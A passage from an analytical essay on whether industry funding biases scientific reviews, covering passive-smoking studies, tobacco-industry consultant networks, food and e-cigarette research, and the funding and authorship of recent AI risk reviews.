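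The correct conclusion was less clear for narrower reviews. Official American bodies had not yet concluded that passive smoking causes heart disease. One of the main meta-analyses on that question, Law, Morris and Wald's *Environmental tobacco smoke exposure and ischaemic heart disease*, appeared only in 1997 and reported a relative risk of 1.30. For some diseases, "no effect" may be correct. Cao and colleagues found no significant association for eight of the 25 conditions they examined, including bladder cancer.

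Some of the ten unaffiliated reviews that judged passive smoking not harmful may therefore have been reasonable. An author writing in 1982, or about bladder cancer, could have reached that conclusion without bias, carelessness or an undisclosed consultancy. Barnes and Bero's abstract does not give the ten reviews' dates, diseases or wording, and the paper's regression estimates for year and topic are too imprecise to show how much either mattered. The same allowance applies to the 29 industry-affiliated reviews, some of which may also have been early or narrow.

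Anyone with the list of 106 reviews could settle much of this by asking assessors whether each conclusion was defensible when the review was written. The assessors would see the review's date, disease and exact conclusion, and a summary of the studies published by then, but not the author's name. Comparing the judgements for reviews with and without tobacco-industry ties would show how often each group was wrong on the evidence of the time, which the original comparison could not show.

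## Separating the effect of money from the choice of whom to fund

Even if assessors found that most of the 29 industry-affiliated "not harmful" reviews were indefensible when they appeared, that would not show how the industry's money was involved. The companies might have paid scientists to change their conclusions. They might instead have hired scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, a practice called selective funding, or paid those doubters to write more reviews than they otherwise would have. Any of these, or a mixture, could have produced Barnes and Bero's figures.

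### Different histories behind the same numbers

The table shows what follows if each explanation, in turn, accounts for the whole difference between the two groups of reviews. The first row is based on the assumption that, without industry money, the 31 industry-affiliated reviews would have concluded "not harmful" 13% of the time, as often as the other reviews did.

| What the industry's money did | The 31 industry-affiliated reviews without it | "Not harmful" share of all reviews without it |
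|---|---|---|
| Changed authors' conclusions | 4 conclude "not harmful" | 14 of 106 (13%) |
| Went to doubters who would have written the same reviews anyway | 29 conclude "not harmful" | 39 of 106 (37%) |
| Paid doubters for reviews they would not otherwise have written | None exist | 10 of 75 (13%) |

All three histories lead to the published percentages and the same odds ratio. In the second, the money had no effect on the literature. In the third, it distorted the literature as much as in the first, although no one's opinion changed.

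The explanations do predict different things about the authors. If payment changed conclusions, an author's writing should become more favourable to the industry after the first payment, and published reviews should be more favourable than early drafts. If the industry hired people who already agreed with it, their earlier papers and letters should show the same doubts, and their views should not shift when payments start or stop. If the industry mainly paid for volume, its authors should have written more reviews each than other reviewers, especially after the payments began.

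Barnes and Bero's comparison cannot test these predictions because it covers published articles, not what their writers believed before they met anyone from the industry. Even the dates of payments would leave some doubt, because a scientist who hopes for a contract might soften a review before any money arrives. It would then look as if the industry had chosen to fund someone who already held that view.

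The industry could also have shelved reviews it disliked. *Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke* (2001), a study of internal company documents, found that the industry kept unfavourable research by its own scientists from becoming public. But shelving alone is unlikely to explain the 1998 result. If commissioned authors had concluded "not harmful" only 13% of the time, the industry would have needed to commission about 218 reviews to get 29 favourable ones, and to shelve about 187 of the rest.

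Bero later wrote that industry sponsorship "appears to influence" reviews' conclusions. The 1998 comparison can't support a claim that strong, and the companies' files are better evidence for it.

### The Sullivan review

One well-documented case of a changed conclusion is a review of secondhand smoke and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. Tong, England and Glantz (2005) reconstructed the case in *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, using 30 company documents that included two drafts of the review and Philip Morris executives' formal comments on the first draft. Two of the researchers independently compared the drafts with the published article.

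Philip Morris executives feared that concern about mothers and babies would create powerful emotional support for smoke-free homes, workplaces and public areas. After the Environmental Protection Agency noted an association between passive smoking and SIDS in 1992, the company's Swiss subsidiary looked for "independent" consultants to write articles. P. N. Lee and Allison Thornton wrote the first, a literature review suggesting that incomplete control for confounding might explain the association. The review failed to attract an influential journal, according to *Tobacco industry pays scientists to challenge secondhand smoke's link to infant death* (2005), a press release from UCSF, Tong and Glantz's university.

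In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned the consultant Frank Sullivan to review all possible risk factors for SIDS, with Susan Barlow as co-author. The company budgeted $50,000 to $100,000 and was to supply the literature review, while Sullivan was to write the paper. One company document described the project as background for a policy on "the acceptability of smoking around children".

Sullivan's first draft concluded that smoking during pregnancy and exposure to smoke after birth each raised the risk independently of the other. Philip Morris's scientific executives sent comments and met Sullivan. The final draft emphasised smoking during pregnancy and called the effects of exposure after birth "less well established".

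The change Sullivan made after the company commented is much stronger evidence of influence than the 1998 percentages, because his first draft shows what he concluded before the comments. Neither his earlier opinions nor the fee alone can explain the change, since he already held those opinions and was already working on the commission when he wrote the first draft.

HealthDay's *Tobacco Giant Downplayed Smoking Link to SIDS* (2005) reported Philip Morris's reply that Sullivan had been free to publish whatever he wished. He may have found the company's comments convincing. Authors often revise after criticism, and the effects of exposure before and after birth are hard to separate because many women who smoke while pregnant also smoke afterwards. But this criticism came from a company with a stake in the answer, and the material Sullivan added all favoured that company: Lee's industry-funded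 review, a 1999 study that found no link but was too small to be reliable, and criticisms of a National Cancer Institute report that had called the link causal.

The published review acknowledged Philip Morris's financial support but not its executives' part in the revision. An investigator could have recorded the tie correctly without knowing that the conclusion had been changed. The conclusion would also have been hard to classify, because "less well established" is a weaker claim than "not harmful".

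By 2004 at least 19 articles had cited Sullivan's industry-funded review. Lee and Thornton's review, also funded by the industry, had been cited only by Sullivan's, which used it as supporting evidence.

The case Tong and colleagues studied does not show how often this happened. They chose to investigate a review that acknowledged tobacco money, and it came out in 2001, too late for the 1998 sample. A related case involves original research, the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study. E. Yano, one of its Japanese investigators, had kept the data and did not know that Lee had published the results. According to Bero, Yano reported in 2005 that Lee's analysis excluded data that did not support the industry's argument about misreported smoking, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

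### How the companies chose their consultants

After the London meeting, Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco wrote the February 1988 note on teams of scientists who would "keep the controversy alive". In it, she also described how Philip Morris looked for these scientists. SourceWatch, a wiki hostile to the industry, quotes the procedure on its page *ETS Consultant conferences*.

Philip Morris first asked one or two scientists in each country to list potential consultants. These coordinators, or the company's lawyers, then asked the people on the list whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They collected CVs and removed obvious "anti-smokers" and people with "unsuitable backgrounds". The remaining scientists received about ten hours of reading and a request for "a genuine opinion as independent consultants". A Philip Morris scientist contacted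 those who wanted to go further.

The procedure didn't require anyone to lie. The request for a genuine opinion suggests that the company wanted people who sincerely doubted the harm, who would also have made better witnesses. But the reading might have changed some minds, so even here it is hard to tell whether the company chose scientists who already had doubts or persuaded them.

SourceWatch's *WhiteCoats (SGDoc 1988)* reproduces more of the note, edited and with commentary. Philip Morris ideally wanted European scientists who had no previous association with tobacco companies and no record on the main issues. This makes selective funding harder to detect, because these scientists had no published opinions on passive smoking to compare with their later reviews. Lawyers would also "filter" the direction of research to avoid sensitive areas. Boyse thought that so much involvement by lawyers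 might scare scientists off, and that many might find the indirect approach "somewhat less than honest".

The network grew quickly. According to a 1988 Tobacco Institute document, the institute had 14 academic scientists working on passive smoking, eight of them hired in the previous three months. Tobacco companies also recruited researchers in Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines, and paid them through the law firm Covington & Burling. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that these consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990.

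Each of the conferences gave a consultant another occasion to write a paper. Bero reports that the Council for Tobacco Research often used its special-project money to help scientists prepare talks and travel to give them. When law firms paid for literature reviews, lawyers selected the projects. All this fits both the explanation that the industry paid to increase the number of papers and Barnes and Bero's suggestion that it was flooding the literature.

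Choosing doubters and funding more of their writing probably explains more of the 94% than rewriting drafts does. A company that has screened out likely opponents will seldom need to argue about a conclusion, which would leave a paper trail. But this is a guess based on the companies' incentives, and confirming it would require the drafts and correspondence behind the 31 reviews.

### How sincere authors can produce a biased literature

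In *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), the philosophers of science Holman and Bruner argue that selective industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual, provided that scientists use different methods and the profession rewards merit. They call this process "industrial selection".

Suppose 100 scientists each write one honest review of passive smoking. Eighty of them pool the studies and conclude that it is harmful. The other 20 count how many studies are statistically significant, find few, and conclude that it is not harmful. Their method is poor because most of the studies were too small to detect a relative risk of 1.2, but they apply it carefully and believe the answer. So far, 20% of the reviews conclude "not harmful".

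A tobacco company now funds those 20 scientists and doesn't interfere with their work. The money buys time and assistants, so each scientist writes three reviews instead of one. Together they now write 60 of the 140 reviews, or 43%.

Their longer publication lists then help them win posts and attract students, who learn the same method. Suppose that, as older scientists retire, the funded group grows from 20 to 30 of the 100. It will write 90 of the next 160 reviews, or 56%. Most new reviews will then give the wrong answer, although nobody has changed a conclusion or seen a company's comments on a draft.

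Holman and Bruner added industrial selection to a formal model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman put forward in 2010. In the model, simulated scientists choose between options, share their results and revise their beliefs about which option is better. Adding industrial selection distorted what the group came to believe. Holman and Bruner also discuss a class of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Honest researchers who measured heartbeats reported success, but some of the drugs turned out to increase deaths. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), another modelling study, makes the related point that the favoured scientists may be using good methods to study a different question.

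*How to Beat Science and Influence People* also describes how selective funding makes publicity more effective. Even an independent scientific community produces some results that are misleading out of context, and a company can share only those with policymakers. Selective funding gives the company more of them to choose from. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues make a similar argument about technology companies, and add that a company can succeed just by convincing regulators that a controversy continues.

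*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* warns that independent grants can make the problem worse without further restrictions. One likely reason is that a funder who rewards good publication records will favour scientists who built theirs with the help of industry money.

These models show that a literature can be biased even if its authors are sincere, which makes it harder to defend one by pointing to its authors' honesty. They can't show that the tobacco consultants were sincere, and Philip Morris did not leave Sullivan to reach his own conclusion.

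### Is it a personal attack?

James Enstrom objected that critics of his 2003 study with Geoffrey Kabat had attacked the authors and their funding instead of the data. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he called it "scientific McCarthyism" to imply misconduct because of an unpopular finding or funder.

Some of Enstrom's complaints have merit. The paper described its funding, including the tobacco money, and the authors' competing interests in more than 200 words. By his account, the American Cancer Society wrote a press release condemning a "Tobacco Industry Study", and critics held a press conference in Miami, before any of them could have read the full version. He also counted more than 150 responses on the BMJ's website and said only about 3% referred to the paper's data. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, defended publishing the paper and later wrote that "it would be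 antiscience to suppress systematically one source of research".

Enstrom is right that a funder's identity cannot make a result false, but Barnes and Bero's argument does not assume that it can. They compared groups of reviews, and an association across 106 articles is not enough to judge any one author.

A reader can also discount a conclusion without accusing its author of anything. Suppose industry-affiliated authors would conclude "not harmful" in 94% of reviews if passive smoking were harmful, and in 99% if it were not. Their conclusion would be very weak evidence that passive smoking is harmless, because they would reach it almost as often if it were harmful (99 ÷ 94 ≈ 1.05). If unaffiliated authors would conclude "not harmful" in 13% of reviews if passive smoking were harmful and 80% if it were not, the same conclusion from them would be about six times as likely if it were harmless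 (80 ÷ 13 ≈ 6). The 99% and 80% are invented, but the reasoning holds whether the affiliated authors were bribed, persuaded or sincere.

This discount applies to a conclusion taken on its own, and it matters less when readers can check more of the work behind it. Enstrom and Kabat published detailed tables, which other researchers could examine and add to their meta-analyses. Readers could not check most of the 106 reviews this way, so they had more reason to ask who the author worked for.

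Asking about funding can also start an inquiry without deciding its outcome. *Background must be examined*, a letter to the BMJ, called for a review of the part tobacco executives and their consultants had played in Enstrom and Kabat's paper, "without prejudging the outcome". Its writers had investigated a passive-smoking paper they had published, and their evidence was later useful in a successful legal action in Switzerland. Enstrom maintains that the industry had no role in conducting, writing or publishing his study. The Sullivan case shows why an acknowledgement of funding cannot settle whether a funder had such a role.

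### Commitments on the other side

Researchers who oppose smoking have interests too. They may exaggerate a harm, or judge weak evidence for it too leniently, because they believe doing so will save lives. The usual name for this is "white hat bias", after the white hats that heroes wore in old Westerns.

The people who exposed the industry also had funders with positions on passive smoking. The American Cancer Society, which supported Bero's chapter, led the criticism of Enstrom. The National Cancer Institute funded Tong and colleagues' study of Sullivan, whose review had criticised the institute's report. Bero also misread the odds ratio in a way that overstated the 1998 result and favoured her argument, although this may have been an ordinary slip, since the BMJ misread the figure too.

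Enstrom gives another possible example. The American Cancer Society said that in 1959 "virtually everyone" was exposed to tobacco smoke, whether or not they had married a smoker. In Enstrom's 1999 survey of people who had never smoked and whose spouses had never smoked, 43.5% of the men and 61.7% of the women reported no regular exposure at work or in daily life. Answers from elderly survivors are weak evidence of exposure in 1959, but they do count against the claim that virtually everyone was exposed.

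White hat bias is a poor explanation for the 1998 result. It would mainly have affected the 65 unaffiliated reviews that found harm. If campaigners who had already made up their minds wrote 40 of those, and we discarded all 40, 10 of the remaining 35 unaffiliated reviews, or 29%, would conclude "not harmful". That is still far below the 94% among industry-affiliated reviews. Campaigners also didn't write the Philip Morris documents. Tong and colleagues chose which documents to discuss, but the files are public, so a sceptic can search for what was left out.

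Selective funding by health organisations is a more serious possibility. Enstrom's study began with a grant from California's Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, which is funded by a cigarette tax and also supported Bero's work. When the programme refused to continue the grant, he turned to the industry's Center for Indoor Air Research, saying he could not get equivalent money elsewhere. The programme may have had sound scientific reasons, but if health funders reject sceptics and tobacco companies fund them, the sceptics join the industry-affiliated group without changing their opinions.

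If refusals by health funders led some authors to take tobacco money, they could have made the association between industry ties and "not harmful" conclusions a good deal stronger. Suppose ten of the 29 industry-affiliated "not harmful" reviews came from authors who took tobacco money only because health funders had refused them. Had those authors stayed unaffiliated and written the same reviews, 19 of 21 affiliated reviews (90%) and 20 of 85 unaffiliated ones (24%) would have concluded "not harmful". The odds ratio would have been about 31 instead of 94. To look for this pattern, an investigator could check which applications health funders rejected and when the applicants first took industry money.

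## Repeating the test on other subjects

Researchers have since compared authors' industry ties with their conclusions on soft drinks, meat, e-cigarettes and medical treatments. In most of these comparisons, authors with ties were more likely than other authors to reach conclusions that suited the industry. The difference was sometimes nearly as large as in the passive-smoking reviews and sometimes too small to distinguish from chance.

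The closest copy of the 1998 test concerns sugary drinks. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013) collected 17 systematic reviews on whether these drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so they counted 18 conclusions. They recorded a tie if a review's authors declared food-industry funding or another financial link to the industry. Two researchers who did not know about the ties classified the conclusions and agreed on 93% of them.

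Five of the six conclusions by authors with ties did not link sugary drinks to weight gain, compared with two of the other 12. The risk ratio is 5.0, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 19.34. The same counts give an odds ratio of 25, with an interval from about 2 to 350.

Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues put reviews that called the evidence insufficient in the same category as reviews that found no link. Of the five industry-linked conclusions in that category, only one put the effect near zero. The other four called the evidence inconclusive or criticised the studies' methods. The result therefore mostly reflects reviews that judged the link unproven, a conclusion the 1998 categories also handled poorly.

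The five reviews are also not fully independent. Forshee and Storey wrote two of them, and Allison co-wrote one of those two and a third. The only author team with a tie that did link the drinks to weight gain had declared a connection to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. Judging by its name, the institute may have an interest in selling water, which competes with sugary drinks. If that review is excluded, no author team with a tie to a sugar or soft-drink business found a link.

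### Ties to rival industries

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) tested what happens when sponsors want opposite answers, using 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. It counted a conclusion as favourable if it reported weight loss, no change or inconclusive evidence, or attributed an apparent weight gain to poor studies.

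The artificial sweetener industry sponsored four of the reviews, and all four were favourable. The sugar and water industries, which compete with it, sponsored another four, and none were favourable. Of the 23 reviews with no known industry sponsor, 15 were also favourable, so the risk ratio for sweetener sponsorship compared with no industry sponsorship is only 1.52 (1.14 to 2.06).

If Mandrioli and colleagues had asked only whether any company paid for a review, they would have found favourable conclusions in 4 of 8 industry-sponsored reviews (50%) and 15 of 23 others (65%). Industry money would have seemed to make little difference, although every sponsored review reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor.

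The same problem arises with tobacco harm reduction, the policy of encouraging smokers to switch to products thought to be safer, such as e-cigarettes or snus (a moist tobacco held in the mouth). Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, collected 826 journal articles on the policy from 1992 to 2016. They recorded the industry funding and affiliations that authors disclosed, and classed each article as supporting the policy, opposing it or neutral. They left the 77 neutral articles out of the main analysis.

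The odds ratio for supporting harm reduction was 59.4 for tobacco-industry ties (interval 10.1 to infinity), 20.9 for e-cigarette ties (5.3 to 180.7) and 2.18 for pharmaceutical ties (1.3 to 3.7). The tobacco interval has no upper limit because only one of the 59 articles with tobacco ties opposed harm reduction.

Hendlin and colleagues used the same categories for all three industries, so different coding rules cannot explain the gap between 59.4 and 2.18. The companies' interests are a more likely explanation. Tobacco and e-cigarette companies sell the products that harm reduction promotes. Pharmaceutical companies sell nicotine patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes, but they may gain if doctors accept long-term nicotine use.

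Support for harm reduction also varied by country. About 65% of articles with a British first author supported it, compared with 35% of those with an American one. Among articles that took a side, the odds ratio was about 3.8, larger than the one for pharmaceutical funding. Hendlin and colleagues did not adjust for country, so part of the pharmaceutical result could reflect where the authors worked. Country could not easily explain the much larger odds ratio of 59 for tobacco-industry funding.

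Vidaña-Perez and colleagues adjusted for country in *The fallacy of science is science*, a study of 697 articles on vaping from 2017 to 2020, and still found a large difference between industries. The odds ratio for a result favourable to vaping was 29.95 (9.84 to 90.98) for declared tobacco ties and 2.87 (1.45 to 5.69) for pharmaceutical ties.

### Ties that authors did not declare

Most of these researchers relied on what authors disclosed. Mandrioli and colleagues also searched databases of declared interests, CVs and the authors' other articles, and found that 13 of the 31 reviews had authors with undeclared food-industry ties. Counting declared and undeclared ties, 18 of 22 reviews by authors with ties were favourable to diet drinks, compared with 1 of 9 by authors without. The risk ratio was 7.36 (1.15 to 47.22). The original abstract misprinted 1 of 9 as 4 of 9, which would make the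 risk ratio less than 2. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) corrected the error in *Correction*.

Their tables also show that a search limited to disclosures would have found almost no association. Six of the nine reviews with declared ties were favourable (67%), against 13 of the other 22 (59%). Three of the nine had rival sponsors and were unfavourable, while 12 of the 13 reviews with undeclared ties were favourable.

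The same two people extracted the reviews' conclusions and the authors' ties, so their extra search may not have been equally thorough for every author.

A larger study suggests that missing declarations also hide industry ties in meat research. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) examined 500 papers from 2014 to 2023 on meat and human health. About 30% were reviews and most of the rest were original studies. They recorded authors' affiliations with the meat industry and any conflicts of interest or funding the papers declared.

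Of the 78 papers with any of these ties, 54 (69%) reached a favourable conclusion about meat, compared with 28 (9%) of the 323 with no tie. Teimouri and colleagues could not tell whether another 99 papers had a tie, and 23% of those were favourable. One would expect a rate between the other two if some of the 99 had undeclared ties, but it does not prove that they did.

Teimouri and colleagues classified conclusions before looking at ties, but a second person checked only a tenth of the classifications. After adjustment for study design and quality, the odds ratio for a favourable conclusion in papers with ties was 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8). They describe these papers as "16 times more likely" to be favourable, which mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio, as the BMJ did with the passive-smoking result. The risk ratio from their counts is about 8.

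Reliance on disclosure may also explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*, Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined 404 publications and found that those declaring a conflict were 2.23 times as likely to be favourable (1.43 to 3.46). The association held for pharmaceutical ties but not for ties to other kinds of company. But only about 12 of the papers declared a tobacco tie. Martinez and colleagues also reported that 37% had no disclosure statement, in an abstract quoted in *E-cig industry-funded research is less likely to find harms* (Glantz, 2019). That is too little information to conclude that tobacco ties made no difference.

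### How much the categories matter

Teimouri and colleagues kept "neutral or mixed" as a separate category, so their counts show how the choice of categories affects the result. Counting only clearly favourable conclusions gives 69% against 9%, a crude odds ratio of 24 and a risk ratio of 8. Counting mixed conclusions as favourable too gives 96% against 36%, which raises the odds ratio to 45 but lowers the risk ratio to 2.7. An investigator who wanted an impressive odds ratio could get one by forcing every paper into a yes-or-no answer.

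A low threshold for harm can have a similar effect. Glantz also reprints the abstract of a study by Pisinger, Godtfredsen and Bender, who compared 94 laboratory studies of e-cigarette liquid and vapour or their effects on cells. Two assessors judged from blinded abstracts whether each study had found a potentially harmful effect or substance. They judged that 95.1% of the papers without a financial conflict of interest had found one, compared with 39.4% of those with a conflict and 7.7% of those related to the tobacco industry. The odds ratio for finding no harm was 66.92 (8.1 to 552.9) for any industry conflict.

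Nearly any chemical of concern could count as potential harm, which helps explain why almost 100% of the independent papers reported it. Odds ratios are large and unstable when a percentage is that close to 100. The percentages for papers with and without a conflict imply an odds ratio of only about 30, so the published figure presumably reflects further adjustment.

These were also experiments, not reviews. A company can choose which device to test, how strongly to heat the liquid and which chemicals to measure, so two laboratories may disagree even if both report accurately. Reviewers of passive smoking were judging much the same published evidence, so differences in judgement are a likelier explanation for their disagreement.

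### Opinion pieces and systematic reviews

Hendlin and colleagues found that tobacco and e-cigarette ties predicted support for harm reduction in both opinion pieces and empirical articles, though one might expect a stronger link in opinion pieces because they have few rules to follow. Letters, commentaries, editorials and other articles without original data or a systematic method made up 61% of the articles they studied. Among these, the odds ratio was 19.1 for tobacco ties (3.0 to 799.5) and 20.1 for e-cigarette ties (3.2 to 860.2). Among the empirical articles, it was 16.4 for e-cigarette ties (2.5 to 701.8), and all 32 articles with tobacco ties supported harm reduction.

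The comparison therefore shows no sign that empirical methods gave protection, but the intervals are wide enough that a large difference is still possible. It also provides little evidence about systematic reviews, since only 24 of the 826 articles were systematic reviews or meta-analyses. Ten of those supported harm reduction, ten opposed it and four were neutral.

The evidence from medicine is weaker than the evidence from food and tobacco. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) examined the question in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, published by Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. They judged it uncertain whether authors' conflicts are associated with reviews' results, but still advised readers to prefer reviews without conflicts and to treat the conclusions of other reviews with scepticism.

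A review's results and conclusions can differ, and an investigator who compares only results will miss the difference. Mandrioli and colleagues found five reviews whose authors reported mostly unfavourable results about diet drinks but reached a favourable conclusion, and all five had authors with industry ties.

Small samples also make the medical studies hard to interpret. *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* covers 23 systematic reviews of melanoma treatments. Nine of the 12 reviews with conflicted authors favoured the treatment, compared with five of the other 11. The odds ratio is 3.6, with an interval from about 0.6 to 21, so the difference was not statistically significant but a strong association is still possible.

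The estimate for clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat patients, is smaller and more precise. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review that put the relative risk of a favourable recommendation at 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) when there was a conflict of interest. That interval excludes a risk ratio as high as the 7 for passive smoking. The effect may be smaller because guideline authors often work in panels, where colleagues can object, or because an author with ties to several competing drug companies has no single product to favour.

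### Comparing the effects

The table lists the results from largest to smallest odds ratio, with risk ratios at the end. An asterisk marks an odds ratio calculated from published counts without adjusting for other factors. Dashes mark percentages missing from the published summaries.

| Study and sample | Tie | Conclusion counted | With tie | Without tie | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
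| Barnes and Bero, 106 reviews | Tobacco funding or sponsored activities | Passive smoking not harmful | 94% | 13% | 88.4 (16.4–476.5) |
| Pisinger and colleagues, 94 laboratory studies | Any industry-related conflict | No potential harm from e-cigarettes | 61% | 5% | 66.9 (8.1–552.9) |
| Hendlin and colleagues, 826 articles | Disclosed tobacco tie | Supports harm reduction | 92% | 41% | 59.4 (10.1–infinity) |
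| Mandrioli and colleagues, 31 reviews | Any food-industry tie, declared or not | Favourable to diet drinks | 82% | 11% | 36* (3.5–375) |
| Vidaña-Perez and colleagues, 697 articles | Declared tobacco tie | Favourable to vaping | – | – | 30.0 (9.8–91.0) |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues, 18 conclusions | Declared food-industry tie | No established link between sugary drinks and weight gain | 83% | 17% | 25* (1.8–347) |
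| Hendlin and colleagues, 826 articles | Disclosed e-cigarette tie | Supports harm reduction | 93% | 41% | 20.9 (5.3–180.7) |
| Teimouri and colleagues, 500 papers | Declared meat-industry tie | Favourable to meat | 69% | 9% | 16.4 (7.5–35.8) |
| Melanoma, 23 systematic reviews | Declared or undeclared conflict | Favours treatment | 75% | 45% | 3.6* (0.6–21) |
| Vidaña-Perez and colleagues, 697 articles | Declared pharmaceutical tie | Favourable to vaping | – | – | 2.9 (1.5–5.7) |
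| Hendlin and colleagues, 826 articles | Disclosed pharmaceutical tie | Supports harm reduction | 71% | 41% | 2.2 (1.3–3.7) |
| Martinez and colleagues, 404 publications | Declared conflict, mostly pharmaceutical | Favourable to e-cigarettes | – | – | Risk ratio 2.2 (1.4–3.5) |
| Clinical guidelines | Conflict of interest | Favourable recommendation | – | – | Risk ratio 1.3 (0.9–1.7) |

The passive-smoking result has the highest odds ratio and the widest gap between percentages, at 80 points. But its interval overlaps those of all the other large results, including the one for meat, so the true association could be about as strong in several of the other subjects.

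The best-supported explanation for why the association varies in size is that some sponsors benefit more clearly from one answer than others do. Hendlin and Vidaña-Perez both found a much stronger association for tobacco ties than for pharmaceutical ties within a single set of articles, and diet-drink reviews with rival sponsors reached opposite conclusions. Comparisons between studies are less reliable because the subjects, categories and definitions of a tie all differ at once.

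The odds ratio can apparently be large even when the evidence is contested. Among harm-reduction articles without industry ties, 41% were in favour and 49% against, yet the odds ratio for tobacco ties was 59. Contested evidence does limit the risk ratio, which in this case could not exceed about 2.4 even if every tobacco-linked article supported the policy. When independent authors disagree this much, their majority view is also a poor guide to who is right.

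The list is not a random sample of subjects. Researchers tend to run this test on industries they already suspect, and a striking association may be easier to publish than a null result. Some of the researchers are also connected. Bero co-wrote the passive-smoking and diet-drink studies, and all of Hendlin's team worked at a University of California centre for tobacco control research. Tests by researchers with different commitments, on subjects picked before anyone knew the answer, would better show the typical effect.

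### When the evidence supports the industry's side

E-cigarettes show that the industry's preferred conclusion can be right. In 2019, Hendlin and colleagues cited three medical bodies that had found too little evidence from randomised trials to recommend e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. Better evidence later came from the Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which pooled seven trials with 2,544 participants. People given nicotine e-cigarettes were 1.59 times as likely to quit as people given nicotine replacement such as patches or gum (confidence interval 1.30 to 1.93), or about four more quitters per 100.

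Lindson and colleagues rated this evidence as high-certainty. They found no sign of serious harm but wanted longer and larger safety studies. Authors with tobacco ties who said that e-cigarettes could help smokers quit were therefore right on that point, whatever their reasons. The review does not settle the wider dispute over harm reduction, which also involves other products and long-term health.

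Readers who distrust industry-funded trials can exclude them and recalculate the average. The results of the seven trials here varied no more than chance would produce, so any industry-funded trials among them did not differ noticeably from the rest. But seven trials are too few to rule out a modest difference.

On some subjects, authors with and without industry ties cannot be compared. Tompson, Alkasaby and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health*, collected 162 reviews of policies aimed at industries such as alcohol, tobacco and gambling. They looked for industry links in funding statements and, where authors had declared none, usually in CVs and other publications. Every gambling review they found had a link to industry. Without unaffiliated reviews to compare these with, nobody could calculate an odds ratio for gambling, even if industry money had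 decided every conclusion.

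## Checking whether AI risk reviews meet the same conditions

The gambling reviews lacked an unaffiliated group. Having one is among the six conditions that made the passive-smoking result clear:

- Every review addressed a question that assessors could reduce to yes or no.
- One industry stood to gain from one of the two answers.
- Outsiders could identify many of the authors' ties to that industry.
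- Each side had published enough reviews to compare.
- Most reviewers without ties had no comparable stake in the answer.
- Later evidence settled which answer was right.

Without disinterested reviewers or a settled answer, an investigator can still calculate an odds ratio but can't tell whose judgement it casts doubt on. If any of the other conditions fails, the ratio itself may mean very little.

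### Who writes and funds AI risk reviews

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of the most prominent AI risk reviews, is the second in a series that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. None of its 30-odd writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. These companies' names are public, whereas Philip Morris commented on the Sullivan review of infant deaths in private. Readers would need the drafts to tell whether the companies' comments changed a conclusion.

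The other official review is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The report gives their names and countries but not their employers, which are listed on a separate UN web page, *Panel Members*. Five members work for large companies that build or sell AI: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Six others founded or ran technology businesses, including the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

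The classification of the whole report therefore depends on how a tie is defined. If only affiliations printed on the publication count, as in the 2011 menthol review, the panel would have no company ties. If one author with a tie is enough, as it seems to have been in 1998, the report is industry-affiliated.

The other four reviews in the table are academic. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the reasons people give for doubting that AI is dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines three arguments against worrying that AI could cause human extinction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety research of five AI companies and six American universities.

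| Review | Question | Conclusion | Authors' employers | Funders and supporters | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | What can general-purpose AI do, what are its risks, and how can people manage them? | Some harms are already happening; others are uncertain but could be severe | Universities, institutes and nonprofits | Governments; the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian institute, ran the secretariat | Writers' employers and the names of company reviewers |
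| United Nations | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | Benefits could be enormous; poor risk management may lead to catastrophe | Mostly universities and institutes; five members at large companies | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Donors without amounts; employers on a separate web page |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Which risks does AI safety research address, and how? | A wide range, many of them in current systems | University of Edinburgh, Carnegie Mellon University | Schmidt Sciences, UK Research and Innovation | Funders and grant numbers |
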